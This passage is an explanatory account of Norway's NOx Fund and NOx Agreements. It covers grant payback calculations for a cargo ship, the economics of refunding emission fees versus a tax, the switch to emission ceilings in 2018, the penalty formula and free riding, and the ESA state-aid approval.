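The table compares the company's position with and without the fund, using the 2015 tax and fee. It assumes that gas cut the ship's emissions by 90%, so a diesel version would have emitted about 87 tonnes a year. It also assumes that gas and diesel cost the same, and it leaves out interest and company tax.

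| | Outside the fund | Member without a grant | Member with a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax or fee with a diesel engine, NOK | 1,670,000 | 348,000 | 348,000 |
| Yearly tax or fee with a gas engine, NOK | 173,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Yearly saving from choosing gas, NOK | 1,497,000 | 312,000 | 312,000 |
| Extra cost of gas, NOK | 29,000,000 | 29,000,000 | 29,000,000 |
| Grant, NOK | 0 | 0 | 23,000,000 |
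| Cost left for the company, NOK | 29,000,000 | 29,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| Payback time | 19 years | 93 years | 19 years |

The payback time is the same for a member with a grant as it is under the full tax. The grant leaves the company with about a fifth of the cost, but the fee is about a fifth of the tax, so the company also saves only about a fifth as much each year. The low fee alone would have given the company almost no reason to choose gas. With the grant, the company has to pay NOK 6 million instead of NOK 29 million, which matters a great deal to a small shipowner.

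Nineteen years is still a long payback time, and the fund says firms want their money back faster than public cost calculations assume. Any other benefit from the new equipment shortens the payback time much more for a company with a grant. If gas also saved the company an assumed NOK 500,000 a year on fuel, the payback time would fall to about seven years with the grant, but only to between fourteen and fifteen under the tax. Johnsen reports that such savings were hard to get in 2015, when sellers in Norway offered LNG at only a small discount to diesel.

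The grant rate also makes a large difference to the payback time. At the early 2015 rate of NOK 200 per kilogram, the *Høydal* would have received NOK 15.6 million, and the payback time would have been 43 years, which helps explain why the fund thought it had to raise the rate.

An SCR system on the same ship would probably have been better value for the fund. Suppose it cost NOK 8 million and cut emissions by 64%, or 56 tonnes. Under the rates from November 2015, the 80% cap would limit the grant to NOK 6.4 million. The company would pay the other NOK 1.6 million and recover it in about seven years, before counting its share of the cost of urea. The fund would pay about NOK 114 per kilogram of yearly reduction, compared with NOK 295 for gas, but it would also have to help pay for the urea for years afterwards.

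On these figures and at the 2015 tax rate, gas would fail the later test for action plans, because three years of tax savings come to about NOK 4.5 million, less than the company's NOK 6 million share. SCR would pass unless urea and other running costs were very high, because its three-year tax savings come to about NOK 3.2 million, twice the company's share.

Gas was sometimes cheaper. According to Høibye, converting the tanker *Bit Viking* cost €7.2 million for a cut of 479 tonnes of NOx a year, or about €15 per kilogram of annual reduction. The *Høydal* was estimated at the time to cost €40 per kilogram.

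### Who runs the fund and who checks it

The fund is an association, founded on 21 May 2008 according to its entry in a company database, *Næringslivets NOx-fond (forening)*. The business organisations behind the NOx Agreement founded it and own it. KS Bedrift, which represents municipally owned companies, became the fifteenth with the second agreement.

In 2019 the board had five members. The employers' organisation NHO provided the chair, and the other four came from organisations for fishing vessel owners, coastal shipping companies, the oil and gas industry and the larger shipowners. Land-based industry had only a deputy member. The board sets the fees and grant rates and decides on every application, so the industries that pay into the fund also decide who gets money from it. The fund publishes the amount, firm and equipment supplier for each grant, though applicants can ask it to wait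 until they have finished the work.

The fund has only a handful of employees, so the board relies heavily on DNV. DNV GL's *Technical advisory for the Norwegian NOx Fund* describes how the company assesses applications, recommends how much to pay and which measures to put first, verifies the results, and helps the fund keep its rules up to date. DNV therefore recommends grants and later judges whether the equipment worked. Its low figures for SCR suggest that it did not simply accept what applicants told it, but it still has some responsibility for both the forecast and the result.

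The state has no seat on the board. Under Miljøverndepartementet's *Miljøavtale om reduksjon av NOx-utslipp for perioden 2011-2017* (2010), the text of the second agreement, it could ask to see the fund's accounts, but its main check was on the overall result. The pollution authority used the business organisations' reports to decide whether they had met the target for each period, and reported its decision to the tax authorities. If a report was late, the authority could estimate emissions itself. It could also ask firms to document their urea use, and it settled doubtful cases about how clean a new installation had to be before its owner could claim credit.

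### How the first two agreements counted emission cuts

The first two agreements set targets for the tonnes of NOx cut by completed measures, not for member firms' total emissions. Compliance therefore depended on how the fund and the authorities calculated each measure's effect.

For an existing ship, the reduction counted towards the target was its normal yearly activity multiplied by the fall in its emission factor after the measure. Normal activity usually meant average yearly fuel use over the previous three years. A new ship was compared with one that only just met current emission standards. A firm could not earn credit by producing less or by closing down.

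The second agreement aimed to cut NOx emissions by 16,000 tonnes by the end of 2017, on top of the first agreement's lowered target of 18,000 tonnes. Surpluses still carried over from one period to the next. The fund's report for 2016 gives the results up to March 2017.

| Deadline | Verified cut in the period, tonnes | Target for the period, tonnes | Surplus carried forward, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
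| March 2009 | 5,030 | 2,000 | 3,030 |
| March 2010 | 5,072 | 4,000 | 4,102 |
| March 2011 | 4,286 | 5,000 | 3,388 |
| December 2011 | 5,493 | 7,000 | 1,881 |
| March 2012 | 1,764 | 3,000 | 645 |
| March 2013 | 2,368 | 2,000 | 1,013 |
| March 2015 | 6,467 | 4,000 | 3,480 |
| March 2017 | 3,468 | 4,000 | 2,948 |

The first four rows cover the first agreement, under which measures cut emissions by 19,881 tonnes against a target of 18,000. In four of the eight periods, new cuts were smaller than the target, and the surplus from earlier years, including 2008 and 2009, made up the difference. In its revised budget for 2017, the government confirmed that the organisations had met their obligations for 2008–2014. The fund reported that it had comfortably met the target for 2015 and 2016.

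That left 3,000 tonnes for 2017, and the surplus covered all but 52 of them. The fund expected about 3,500 tonnes from projects due that year, though it warned that some would be late or fall short. The organisations therefore very likely met the combined target of 34,000 tonnes. *Støtteordninger NOx fondet* (Rasai, 2019), a talk by one of the fund's senior advisers, gives a total of 36,000 tonnes since 2008, but by then firms had had another year and a half to complete measures.

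Meeting these targets did not require member firms' emissions to fall by the same amount. Once DNV had verified a cut, it stayed in the accounts even if the ship later sailed more, sailed less or left Norway. From 2008 to 2013, the taxable emissions that member firms reported fell by about 4,800 tonnes, from 93,811 to 88,973, while the fund counted about 24,000 tonnes of cuts by March 2013. The gap does not prove that the equipment failed, because the number of member firms rose from 490 to 756, activity changed, and some of the cuts came from industrial processes outside the tax. But the method could not guarantee the state a particular level of emissions, and from 2018 the third agreement replaced it with ceilings on total emissions.

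## 2012–2024: The economics of refunding fees as abatement grants

For the cargo ship *Høydal*, a low fee combined with a grant gave the same payback time as the full tax. The same calculation applies to a whole industry, and since 2012 economists have used it to study when a low fee with grants can replace a high tax and what society loses by the switch.

### How a fee of NOK 5 can match a tax of NOK 25

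Suppose a fund charges a fee f per kilogram of NOx and refunds a share s of what firms spend on abatement. A firm that removes one more kilogram saves f in fees. It pays only the share 1 − s of the cost itself, because the fund pays the rest. It therefore keeps abating until its own part of the marginal abatement cost (MAC) equals the fee:

(1 − s) × MAC = f

Under a tax t with no refund, the firm would stop where MAC = t. For the fund to produce the same abatement, the fee has to be

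f = t(1 − s)

If the fund pays 80% of the cost, the fee only needs to be a fifth of the tax. *Refunding Emissions Taxes* (Bontems, 2018), a theoretical paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses the same condition.

The fund can't choose f and s freely, because the fees have to pay for the grants. If firms still emit E kilograms a year after abatement and spend K kroner a year on it, the budget balances when

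fE = sK

Putting the previous equation into this one gives t(1 − s)E = sK, and therefore

s = tE / (K + tE) and f = tK / (K + tE)

This example assumes emissions of 80 million kilograms (roughly what the taxed sectors emitted in 2024), a tax of NOK 25 per kilogram, and an invented NOK 500 million a year in abatement spending. The tax would raise NOK 2,000 million, so the grant share s is 2,000/2,500, or 0.8, and the fee f is NOK 5 per kilogram. The fund collects NOK 400 million in fees and pays out the same amount in grants.

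Under the tax, the firms would spend NOK 500 million on abatement and NOK 2 billion on tax. Under the fund, they spend NOK 100 million of their own money on abatement and NOK 400 million on fees, which together equal the cost of the abatement. The state gives up the NOK 2 billion in tax. Grieg and colleagues estimate that the real loss of tax revenue is also around NOK 2 billion a year.

A low fee becomes harder to maintain as the target gets stricter. Suppose the same firms emitted 120 million kilograms before any abatement, and their marginal cost rises steadily from zero to NOK 25 as they remove the first 40 million. If they must remove 60 million, the marginal cost reaches NOK 37.50 and yearly spending rises to NOK 1,125 million. The formulas then give a refund of two-thirds and a fee of NOK 12.50. The tax would have to rise by half, but the fee has to rise to two and a half times its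 earlier level, because the fund must pay for more abatement while charging for fewer emissions. The real fund also had to raise its fees steeply once its obligations became stricter in 2018.

### What the derivation takes for granted

All the quantities are yearly flows, but the real fund's grants are one-off payments, so K has to be the equipment's cost spread over its life. A new fund has to pay for many years of abatement out of its first few years of fees, so it may run short even if the formula balances in the long run.

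The derivation also assumes that every firm pays the same fee and gets the same refund share. All firms then cut emissions until their marginal cost reaches NOK 25, so the cuts are divided among them as cheaply as under a tax. A firm that pays a higher fee or gets a larger share back will make more expensive cuts than the others.

The fund must also distinguish abatement from other spending. Suppose the firms in the first example include NOK 100 million a year that they would have spent anyway to replace worn-out engines. To keep the same incentive, the fund has to lower the refund to 77% and raise the fee to NOK 5.77. Emissions don't change, but firms with nothing to replace now pay for other firms' new engines. In this case, poor additionality transfers money between members. It becomes wasteful if firms buy equipment they don't need because the fund is paying for most of it.

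Finally, the derivation holds production fixed, and this assumption matters most to economists who compare the fund with a tax.

### When firms can also produce less

A shipping company can cut its emissions by cancelling a sailing that earns little. Suppose a sailing emits 100 kilograms of NOx and earns a profit of NOK 1,500 before any tax or fee. The company would cancel it under a tax of NOK 25 per kilogram, because it would owe NOK 2,500. If it instead paid a fee of NOK 5 per kilogram, it would owe only NOK 500 and keep the sailing. The grant wouldn't change that decision because it only pays for equipment. Another firm would then have to spend about NOK 2,500 on equipment to remove the same 100 kilograms, when cancelling the sailing would have cost only NOK 1,500 in lost profit.

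Hagem, Hoel and Sterner (2020) prove in *Refunding Emission Payments* that this happens in general. In their model, each firm can abate by cutting production or buying equipment. Under a tax, it does both until the last kilogram abated costs the same either way. When a fund pays part of the equipment cost, the firm still weighs its lost profit against the fee, but only its own share of the equipment cost. It therefore buys equipment that costs more per kilogram than a further cut in production would. For the same total abatement, the firm must have more equipment and higher output under the fund than under the tax. The proof requires production costs to rise with output. It also requires firms to use more of both methods when they abate more, or something close to that.

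The same paper compares this arrangement, expenditure-based refunding, with output-based refunding, which Sweden has used for NOx from large boilers and similar plants since 1992. Under output-based refunding, firms pay a fee on emissions and get the money back in proportion to what they produce. For example, two plants each produce 100 units of heat. One emits 100 kilograms of NOx and the other 50, and the fee is NOK 25 per kilogram. The fees total NOK 3,750, and each plant gets back half, NOK 1,875. The dirtier plant pays NOK 625 net and the cleaner one earns NOK 625.

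This refund preserves the incentive to buy equipment, since a plant that cleans its exhaust pays less in fees and still gets its refund. But a plant that produces less loses part of its refund, so firms cut emissions less by reducing output than they would under a tax of the same size. The fee must therefore be higher than the tax to reach the same target, whereas under expenditure-based refunding it can be lower.

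The table shows this for an invented industry of identical firms that must cut its NOx emissions from 120 to 80 million kilograms a year. The marginal cost of equipment rises by NOK 0.625 for each million kilograms removed, as in the earlier example. The marginal cost of cutting production rises four times as fast. An extra unit of output causes as much NOx as the average unit, so under output-based refunding the refund on that unit exactly cancels the fee.

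| | Tax | Expenditure-based refunding | Output-based refunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax or fee, NOK per kg | 20.00 | 4.59 | 25.00 |
| Share of equipment cost refunded | None | 81% | None |
| Removed by producing less, million kg | 8.0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Removed by equipment, million kg | 32.0 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| Cost of equipment, NOK million | 320 | 455 | 500 |
| Profit lost by producing less, NOK million | 80 | 4 | 0 |
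| Total cost of abatement, NOK million | 400 | 459 | 500 |
| Net revenue for the state, NOK million | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| Total cost to firms, NOK million | 2,000 | 459 | 500 |

Reaching the target costs 15% more with the fund than with the tax. The difference depends on how easily firms can cut production. If production cuts were as cheap as equipment, the fund would cost 49% more than the tax, and if firms could not cut production at all, it would cost no more.

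In Norway the penalty was probably modest. Grieg and colleagues examined 7,334 annual company results from 2008 to 2022 and found that paying the full tax would have turned a profit into a loss in 217 of them, or 3%. These companies employed 0.7% of the people working at profitable companies, so the tax would probably have closed few businesses. But the calculation assumes that firms would have kept the same level of activity, and a shipping company can drop its least profitable sailings without being close to closure.

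Output-based refunding is the more expensive of the two refunds in the table, but not in every case. According to Hagem and colleagues, the ranking depends on how much emissions grow when an industry expands its output and its equipment by the same percentage. If emissions grow by a smaller percentage, which they find most plausible, expenditure-based refunding leads to lower output and a lower total cost. If emissions grow by a larger percentage, output-based refunding is cheaper. They derive this for identical firms and a simple emission function, so it is only a rough guide to any real industry.

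### Which firms prefer which refund

Under expenditure-based refunding, every firm is worse off than it would be with no policy, because it pays a fee and gets back only part of what it spends on equipment. Firms therefore like such a fund only when the alternative is a tax. Under output-based refunding, a firm that is much cleaner than average can get back more than it pays without cutting its emissions further.

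Dirty firms tend to prefer the Norwegian kind of fund because they pay the fee on a lot of emissions, and the fee is much lower than under output-based refunding. Hagem and colleagues show that if firms differ only in their initial emissions and disagree about which refund they want, all firms above a certain level of initial emissions prefer expenditure-based refunding and all firms below it prefer output-based refunding.

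They think that the main beneficiaries in Norway were firms that got a large subsidy for a major refit their ships would soon have needed anyway. In Sweden the main beneficiaries were plants with low emissions per unit of heat. The Swedish refund also split the industry lobby, because about half the firms earned money from the charge, and the government could later raise it without much opposition. The Norwegian fund bought off the whole lobby with a low fee.

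Norway could not easily have copied the Swedish rule. The Swedish plants all produce heat, which inspectors can measure at each furnace, but a ferry, a trawler and an oil platform have no common unit of output that a fund could use to divide the money. Continuously measuring exhaust was also unrealistic on ships, so a rule that rewards verified equipment suited them better.

### Paying for kilograms instead of equipment

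A third rule is to pay firms for each kilogram of emissions they cut, however they cut it, which avoids the bias towards equipment altogether. In *Refunded emission payments scheme*, a working paper from the University of Bergen, Heimvik (2020) studies a fund that does this. Under this rule, the firm's incentive is the fee plus the grant, as it was for the ferry company and the factory in the first example of a refund. If the two add up to the best possible tax, the firm makes the same choices about production and equipment as it would under that tax.

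The budget then determines how to divide the tax between fee and grant. If emissions fall to a fraction x of their original level, the grant must be x times the tax and the fee 1 − x times the tax. Emissions from the ferry company and the factory fell to 60% of their original level, so a grant of NOK 9 and a fee of NOK 6 replaced the tax of NOK 15. In the invented industry above, the fee would be NOK 6.67 and the grant NOK 13.33. The firms would remove 8 million kilograms by producing less and 32 million with equipment. This would cost them NOK 400 million in total, as under the tax, but they would pay nothing net to the state.

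Heimvik also models the industry over time. The state sets a path of falling emissions, and firms build up a stock of equipment that wears out. The result holds along the whole path if the fund adjusts the fee and the grant as the target changes. The fee has to rise as emissions fall, but the grant can rise or fall, because a higher marginal cost raises it and falling fee revenue lowers it.

Output-based refunding can reach the same targets in this model, but not at the lowest cost. It also works less well when one firm is very large, because a firm with half the industry's output gets half of its own fee back and so has much less reason to cut emissions. Amundsen and Heimvik (2024) reach the same ranking in *Refunded NOx-Emission Payments Scheme* and recommend refunding by emission cuts if the state can't use a single tax or a quota system.

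In Heimvik's numerical examples, which firms gain depends partly on how the fund refunds its fees. Firms with high emissions per unit of output gain when the fund pays for emission cuts, because they have more to cut, but they do worst under output-based refunding. Firms with cheap or effective equipment gain under both rules. The figures come from assumed cost curves, not the NOx Fund's records, so they show only the direction of each effect.

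Paying firms to cut emissions requires knowing what each would have emitted with no policy. That figure is fixed in Heimvik's model, but a real fund has to estimate it, and each firm has an incentive to inflate the estimate. Hagem and colleagues reject such payments as a perverse output subsidy. That criticism is too strong if the figure is fixed, because a firm that expands then pays the fee and loses the grant on each extra kilogram it emits. But if the figure grows with production, or if new firms can claim one, firms can earn money by planning to pollute and then not doing so.

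The fund would also have to pay companies to produce less, or even close. Norway's second NOx Agreement ruled out credit for either, and an association of business organisations would find such payments awkward to defend. Heimvik acknowledges that the actual fund supports only technical installations and argues that this makes it less efficient.

Bontems proposes another fix, in which the fund keeps its low fee and equipment grants and adds a charge on output to make up for the pollution that the low fee leaves unpriced. If all firms are identical, the right combination has exactly the same effect as the tax and still returns the money to the industry. If firms differ, the authorities have to set the charge separately for each one, which requires knowing far more about each firm than a simple tax does.

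### Why governments may still want a refund

All these comparisons use an ideal tax as the standard, which parliament may not pass. A low tax is a more realistic alternative. In the invented industry, the fund cost firms NOK 459 million. A plain tax costing them the same amount would be about NOK 4 per kilogram and would cut emissions by only 8 million kilograms, compared with 40 million under the fund. The fund therefore achieves five times the reduction for the same cost to industry, which is a much better argument for it than any claim that it is efficient.

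It fits Norway's position in 2007, when the tax was far below the NOK 50–60 per kilogram cost of the most expensive measures needed. With an 80% grant, a fee of NOK 10–12 per kilogram gives firms a reason to carry out even those measures. It is impossible to know whether parliament would have accepted the full tax without an exemption, because it adopted both in the same budget. Hagem and colleagues note that powerful lobbies may exaggerate the harm a tax would do, and the small number of loss-making companies in the Norwegian estimate suggests there was some exaggeration in Norway.

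Politicians may also want to keep production up, in which case the bias towards equipment is partly an advantage. A tax that drives a factory abroad eliminates jobs at home and may just move the emissions. Hagem and colleagues show that a fund could hold production at its original level and still reach any emission target by refunding partly for output and partly for equipment. This result holds for identical firms, under the same condition on emissions that makes expenditure-based refunding cheaper than output-based refunding.

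Another defence is that real firms don't respond to a tax as smoothly as firms in the models. Grieg and colleagues list four possible reasons. Small firms may not know which measures exist. Owners may demand a higher return than society would, or be unwilling to risk money on new technology. Banks may refuse to lend to a small shipping company with a lot of debt. In each case, a grant could lead to more abatement than a tax with the same incentive on paper. The researchers' interviews suggested that these obstacles exist to some extent, but their data could not show how much the obstacles matter.

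Refunding also has drawbacks that the models leave out. The state gives up revenue it could have used to lower other taxes that discourage work or investment. And firms that get their fees back do not pay for the damage their remaining emissions cause, which violates the principle that the polluter should pay.

### How well the models describe the real fund

The fund pays a rate per kilogram of NOx cut but caps the grant at a share of the project's cost. When the cap applies, the fund works like expenditure-based refunding. Otherwise it pays for each kilogram cut, much as Heimvik proposes, except that the reductions must come from equipment.

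If the fund pays 80% of the cost, a firm has little reason to haggle, because it bears only NOK 200,000 of a NOK 1 million price increase. It may even gain by overstating the cost. A firm that reports a NOK 10 million installation as costing NOK 12 million would receive NOK 9.6 million and pay only NOK 400,000 itself. Hagem and colleagues warn that firms may then choose the equipment whose true cost is hardest to check, rather than the equipment that removes NOx most cheaply. DNV's review of costs is the fund's main protection. The rate per kilogram also helps, because once a project reaches that limit, the firm pays all further costs itself.

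Solving the simple formula f = t(1 − s) for t shows how high a tax would have given firms the same incentive to buy equipment as the fee and grant together. Hagem, Bjart Holtsmark and Sterner did this in 2014, according to Grieg and colleagues. The tax has to be four times the fee if the grant covers 75% of the cost, and five times if it covers 80%.

The next table adds the rate limit. It uses the highest share for most equipment (80% in 2016 and 70% in 2020) and rates of NOK 250 in 2016 and NOK 200 or 400 in 2020. It assumes equipment lasts ten years and costs nothing to run, and it leaves out interest.

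| Year and sector | Fee, NOK per kg | Equivalent tax, share limit only | Equivalent tax, both limits | Actual tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, shipping and others | 4.00 | 20 | 20 | 21.17 |
| 2016, oil and gas | 11.00 | 55 | 36 | 21.17 |
| 2020, shipping and others | 10.50 | 35 | 30.50–35 | 22.69 |
| 2020, oil and gas | 16.50 | 55 | 36.50–55 | 22.69 |

In 2016, for example, an oil company that removed one kilogram of NOx a year saved NOK 110 in fees over ten years and could get a grant of up to NOK 250. It would therefore install equipment costing up to NOK 360, or NOK 36 for each kilogram removed over that time.

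For shipping, the fund gave almost the same incentive in 2016 as the tax would have, and a clearly stronger one by 2020. Grieg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the ratio of tax to fee. They can't say whether the first two agreements cut emissions more or less than the tax alone would have, but they are more confident that the third has done better than the tax.

Oil and gas companies always had a stronger incentive than the tax would have given them, yet they carried out few measures before 2015. Grieg and colleagues think this is because cuts offshore are expensive. An incentive of NOK 36 per kilogram has no effect if the cheapest available measure costs NOK 60. The two fees also break the rule that all firms should face the same marginal cost, since an oil company could have reason to spend NOK 36 to cut a kilogram when a shipowner would turn down a cut costing NOK 21. In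 practice, measures in the petroleum sector were not significantly more expensive than those elsewhere, so the loss from having two fees was probably small.

The models also assume that any spending on abatement earns a refund, whereas the real fund pays only for projects it has approved. Grieg and colleagues found that nearly all eligible applicants get support, so the difference matters mainly for measures the fund considers ineligible. In 2016, a shipowner who cut emissions by sailing more slowly, with no new equipment, saved the fund's fee of NOK 4 per kilogram, but would have saved NOK 21.17 under the tax. But the fund can also pay for cheap cuts at firms the NOx tax does not cover, which the tax as now designed would not bring about however high it was set.

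## 2018–2025: Emission ceilings and penalties

The environment ministry and the 15 business organisations signed the third NOx Agreement on 24 May 2017. Under the first two agreements, the organisations had to show by calculation that new equipment had cut emissions by a set number of tonnes. Under the third, they have to keep total emissions from the sources it covers below a ceiling, even if shipping, fishing or oil production grows.

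### From calculated cuts to total emissions

Grieg and colleagues explain the difference with a ship that uses 100 megawatt-hours of energy a year and emits 5 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, or 500 kilograms a year. New equipment halves the ship's emission rate, which earns the organisations credit for a 250-kilogram cut. If the ship then sails twice as much, it emits 500 kilograms again. The organisations kept the credit under the first two agreements, but under the third, only the 500 kilograms the ship actually emits count.

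The change moved the risk of rising activity from the state to the firms. Norway's treaty limits apply to national emissions, so when activity rose under the old agreements, the state had to find the missing cuts elsewhere. Now the firms have to find them. NOx-fondet reports that boats carrying live fish for salmon farms had become bigger, and that some of this traffic had moved from vessels with engines too small to be taxed to taxable ones. Cruise ships also emitted 209 tonnes more in 2019 than in 2018. Such growth uses up room under the ceiling, and so do new members, because the ceiling stays the same when more firms join.

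The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *NOx tax exemption for 2018–2025* (2018), the decision that approved the new scheme, gives the reasons for the change. The organisations would have to consider past, current and expected activity when choosing measures, which should make the agreement more efficient and better for the environment. Firms would also have more freedom in how they cut emissions. For example, reducing production would now count towards the target.

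Grieg and colleagues think the ceilings make the agreement more like a system of emission quotas. They cite the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 comparison of taxes and quantity limits. The two would work equally well if a government knew every firm's costs. Without that knowledge, a tax fixes the price of emitting but leaves the amount uncertain, while a limit does the opposite. Norway had promised other countries a specific level of emissions, so a limit suited it better, even though nobody could know how much removing the last tonne would cost.

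Ceilings also make firms' emission reports more important, because the authorities now use them to judge compliance. Many firms had used standard emission factors, which can be too high for a particular engine. Reported emissions from mobile oil rigs fell by 11% from 2018 to 2019, but some of that fall came from better measurement rather than lower emissions. NOx-fondet says that an important reason for the fall was more use of factors specific to each source.

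The penalty for exceeding a ceiling gives firms a reason to correct emission figures that are too high, but also a reason to underreport. As a check, firms must report the same figures to the fund, the tax administration and the Norwegian Environment Agency, which is now the pollution authority. The fund can also order a firm to measure its emissions. According to Finansdepartementet, the agency handles applications to use source-specific emission factors.

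### The ceilings

The agreement covers everything the NOx tax covers, except sources funded by the state budget. It also covers untaxed emissions from industrial processes in sectors such as paper, chemicals, cement and metals. Together these sources produce about 60% of Norway's NOx. Each ceiling applies to two years combined, so lower emissions in one year can offset higher emissions in the other.

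The original text set a ceiling of 192,000 tonnes for 2018–2019, falling by 10,000 tonnes each two-year period to 162,000 for 2024–2025. It assumed that the covered sources had emitted 97,000 tonnes in 2016. A quality check later in 2017 put the figure at 102,255 tonnes, and in December the ministry raised every ceiling by 10,510 tonnes, or 5,255 a year. The promised cut in annual emissions between 2016 and 2024–2025 stayed at 16,000 tonnes.

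The final ceilings appear in Klima- og miljødepartementet's *Tillegg for perioden 2026-2027 til Miljøavtale om reduksjon av NOx-utslipp* (2022), the supplement that later extended the agreement. Firms owe a penalty only if emissions exceed the ceiling by more than 3%, except in the last period, when they owe one for any excess.

| Period | Ceiling, tonnes | Yearly average, tonnes | Firms owe a penalty above, tonnes | Official emissions where available, tonnes |
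|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 202,510 | 101,255 | 208,585 | 198,591 |
| 2020–2021 | 192,510 | 96,255 | 198,285 | – |
| 2022–2023 | 182,510 | 91,255 | 187,985 | – |
| 2024–2025 | 172,510 | 86,255 | 177,685 | – |
| 2026–2027 | 161,000 | 80,500 | 161,000 | Period not over |

Emissions in 2018–2019 were 3,919 tonnes, or 1.9%, below the ceiling. They would have been 3.4% above the original ceiling of 192,000 tonnes, enough for a penalty of about half the tax. This shows how much depended on the estimate for one year. It doesn't prove that the ministry let the firms off, because the quality check probably raised the count for later years as well as for 2016. Grieg and colleagues report that firms had faced no penalty by April 2024, by which time the agency's decisions on the first two periods were due.

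### The penalty

The agency has until 1 May after each two-year period to send the parties a preliminary assessment, and until 15 June to decide whether the organisations have met the ceiling. If they have not, it reports the percentage overshoot to the tax authorities, and firms must pay by 18 July. The NOx Fund's contract with its members gives the formula:

penalty per kilogram = 15 × X × Y

X is the percentage by which total emissions exceed the ceiling, and Y is the ordinary tax rate. A firm pays the penalty on all its taxable emissions in both years. The penalty can't exceed the tax, and it reaches that limit when emissions are 6.67% over the ceiling. The table uses the 2026 tax rate of NOK 26.94.

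| Overshoot | Share of the tax owed, periods up to 2024–2025 | Share of the tax owed, 2026–2027 | Penalty in 2026–2027, NOK per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 15% | 4.04 |
| 3% | None | 45% | 12.12 |
| 4% | 60% | 60% | 16.16 |
| 5% | 75% | 75% | 20.21 |
| 6.67% or more | 100% | 100% | 26.94 |

In the periods with a 3% margin, firms owe nothing if the overshoot is exactly 3%, but one more tonne costs them 45% of the tax on everything they emitted, because the formula counts from the ceiling rather than the margin. Once the overshoot passes 6.67%, further emissions don't raise the rate.

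Suppose emissions in 2026–2027 come to 162,610 tonnes, 1,610 tonnes or 1% over the ceiling, and 140,000 tonnes of this is taxable. If the tax rate stays the same in 2027, the penalty is NOK 4.04 per kilogram of taxable emissions. A company with one ship that emits 80 tonnes a year owes this on two years of emissions, or 160,000 kilograms, which comes to about NOK 647,000. All the firms together owe about NOK 566 million. That is roughly NOK 350 for each kilogram over the ceiling, or 13 times the tax. As a group, they therefore have a strong reason to stay below the ceiling. They would have owed nothing for a 1% overshoot in any earlier period.

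Some emissions in the example are untaxable because industrial process emissions count towards the ceiling but have never been subject to the tax. The penalty partly withdraws the tax exemption, so it apparently doesn't apply to process emissions. These made up about 12% of the total in 2018–2019, according to the fund's figures.

Firms pay the penalty on top of the fund's fees, which they don't get back, so a member can end up worse off than if it had never joined. The first agreement prevented this by limiting a firm's fee and tax together to what it would have paid outside the fund. In 2023 the tax was NOK 24.46 per kilogram, and the fund charged NOK 17 for oil and gas and NOK 11 for everyone else. With the maximum penalty, a shipping company would have paid NOK 35.46 per kilogram and an oil company NOK 41.46.

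The margin for error, however, grew. Under the second agreement, firms owed tax if the organisations achieved less than 90% of their target, so the margin was 10% of the required cut. For the 2015–2016 target of 4,000 tonnes, that was 400 tonnes. The new margin is 3% of the ceiling on total emissions, which came to 6,075 tonnes for 2018–2019. The organisations needed more room than before because they now had to answer for growth they could not control.

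### Free riding under a shared ceiling

As under the first agreement, the penalty doesn't depend on a firm's own record, so each firm can free ride by doing nothing and hoping the others cut emissions.

The example above shows how strong the temptation is. If the company with one ship had cut its emissions by 10 tonnes over the two years, the penalty would have fallen by about NOK 0.025 per kilogram for everyone. The company would have saved about NOK 44,000, nearly all of it because it had 10 tonnes less to pay for, and the other firms would have saved about NOK 3.5 million between them. The company would have paid for the equipment, apart from any grant, and received just over 1% of the total saving.

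Large emitters have less reason to free ride, because they would pay a larger share of any penalty. A company with a fifth of all taxable emissions would get about a fifth of the saving from a lower rate. This probably helps the scheme, since oil and gas platforms and rigs accounted for 44% of the covered emissions in 2019. But for most of the 840 firms that belonged to the agreement that year, the penalty alone was a very weak reason to buy equipment. Firms also learn whether they owe the penalty only after the period ends, which is too late to avoid it.

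The fund therefore has to give each firm an incentive to help meet the shared target, and its most important tool is the fee. A firm pays for every kilogram it emits, whatever the others do. The board can raise the fee up to the tax rate if needed to meet the target, but it must consult the business organisations concerned and give firms three months' notice.

Grants work in the same way, because a firm gets one only for its own measures. In 2018 and 2019 the fund promised up to NOK 4.9 billion to 196 projects expected to cut emissions by about 14,700 tonnes a year, nearly the whole cut required by 2024–2025. The fund wanted a large reserve because it expected some projects never to happen, others to achieve less than promised, and growth to cancel out part of the rest.

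The fund can also put pressure on individual firms. Members must update their action plans every two years. In special cases, the fund can set a running fine before it has established a breach, to make a firm carry out a measure or keep it working. It can still expel a firm that seriously breaks the contract, normally after giving it 30 days to fix the breach.

These powers are of little use against a firm that follows the rules but doesn't cut its emissions. A firm that pays its fees, reports correctly and honestly finds no cost-effective measure for its plan has met its obligations, however much it emits. For such firms, the fee matters more than the threat of expulsion. By 2020, the fee and grant together gave shipping companies a stronger incentive to buy equipment than the tax would have, so free riding was probably a smaller problem than one would expect from the collective penalty.

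A few industrial plants with process emissions have not joined the agreement and don't report to the fund. The fund takes their emissions from the agency's figures and counts them in the total it compares with the ceiling. These plants pay neither the tax nor the fee on their process emissions, and the fund can't use expulsion as a penalty because they aren't members.

### The approval of 2018

Norway notified ESA of the new exemption on 22 December 2017, and ESA approved it two months later. The exemption was estimated to cost about NOK 14 billion in lost tax over eight years. ESA again classed it as state aid and found it lawful, using much the same tests as in 2008. It described the new form of the target as one of several "non-material modifications". That may be right for state aid law, since firms still got a full exemption in return for a collective promise, but the promise had changed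 a great deal.

ESA seems to have misunderstood how the ceilings work when it argued that the exemption favoured certain firms because only those "able to comply with the emission ceilings" would benefit. A firm can benefit without cutting its own emissions, as long as total emissions are low enough. ESA also didn't discuss the 3% margin, the cap or free riding when it accepted that the penalty was effective.

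Some of the evidence that the full tax would hurt firms came from two reports that the NOx Fund had commissioned from the consultancy Vista Analyse. According to ESA, the tax at its 2016 rate would have taken 15% of the total profit of ferries and fast passenger boats. The effect on production costs in offshore oil and gas was limited, but ESA pointed out that the sector's revenue and profit had fallen since. Grieg and colleagues later estimated that paying the tax instead of the fund's fees would have lowered operating profit by 6% in shipping and 0.1% in petroleum. These estimates measure only the extra cost above the fees, so they are not directly comparable with ESA's figures, but the petroleum estimate makes the case for exempting oil companies look weak.

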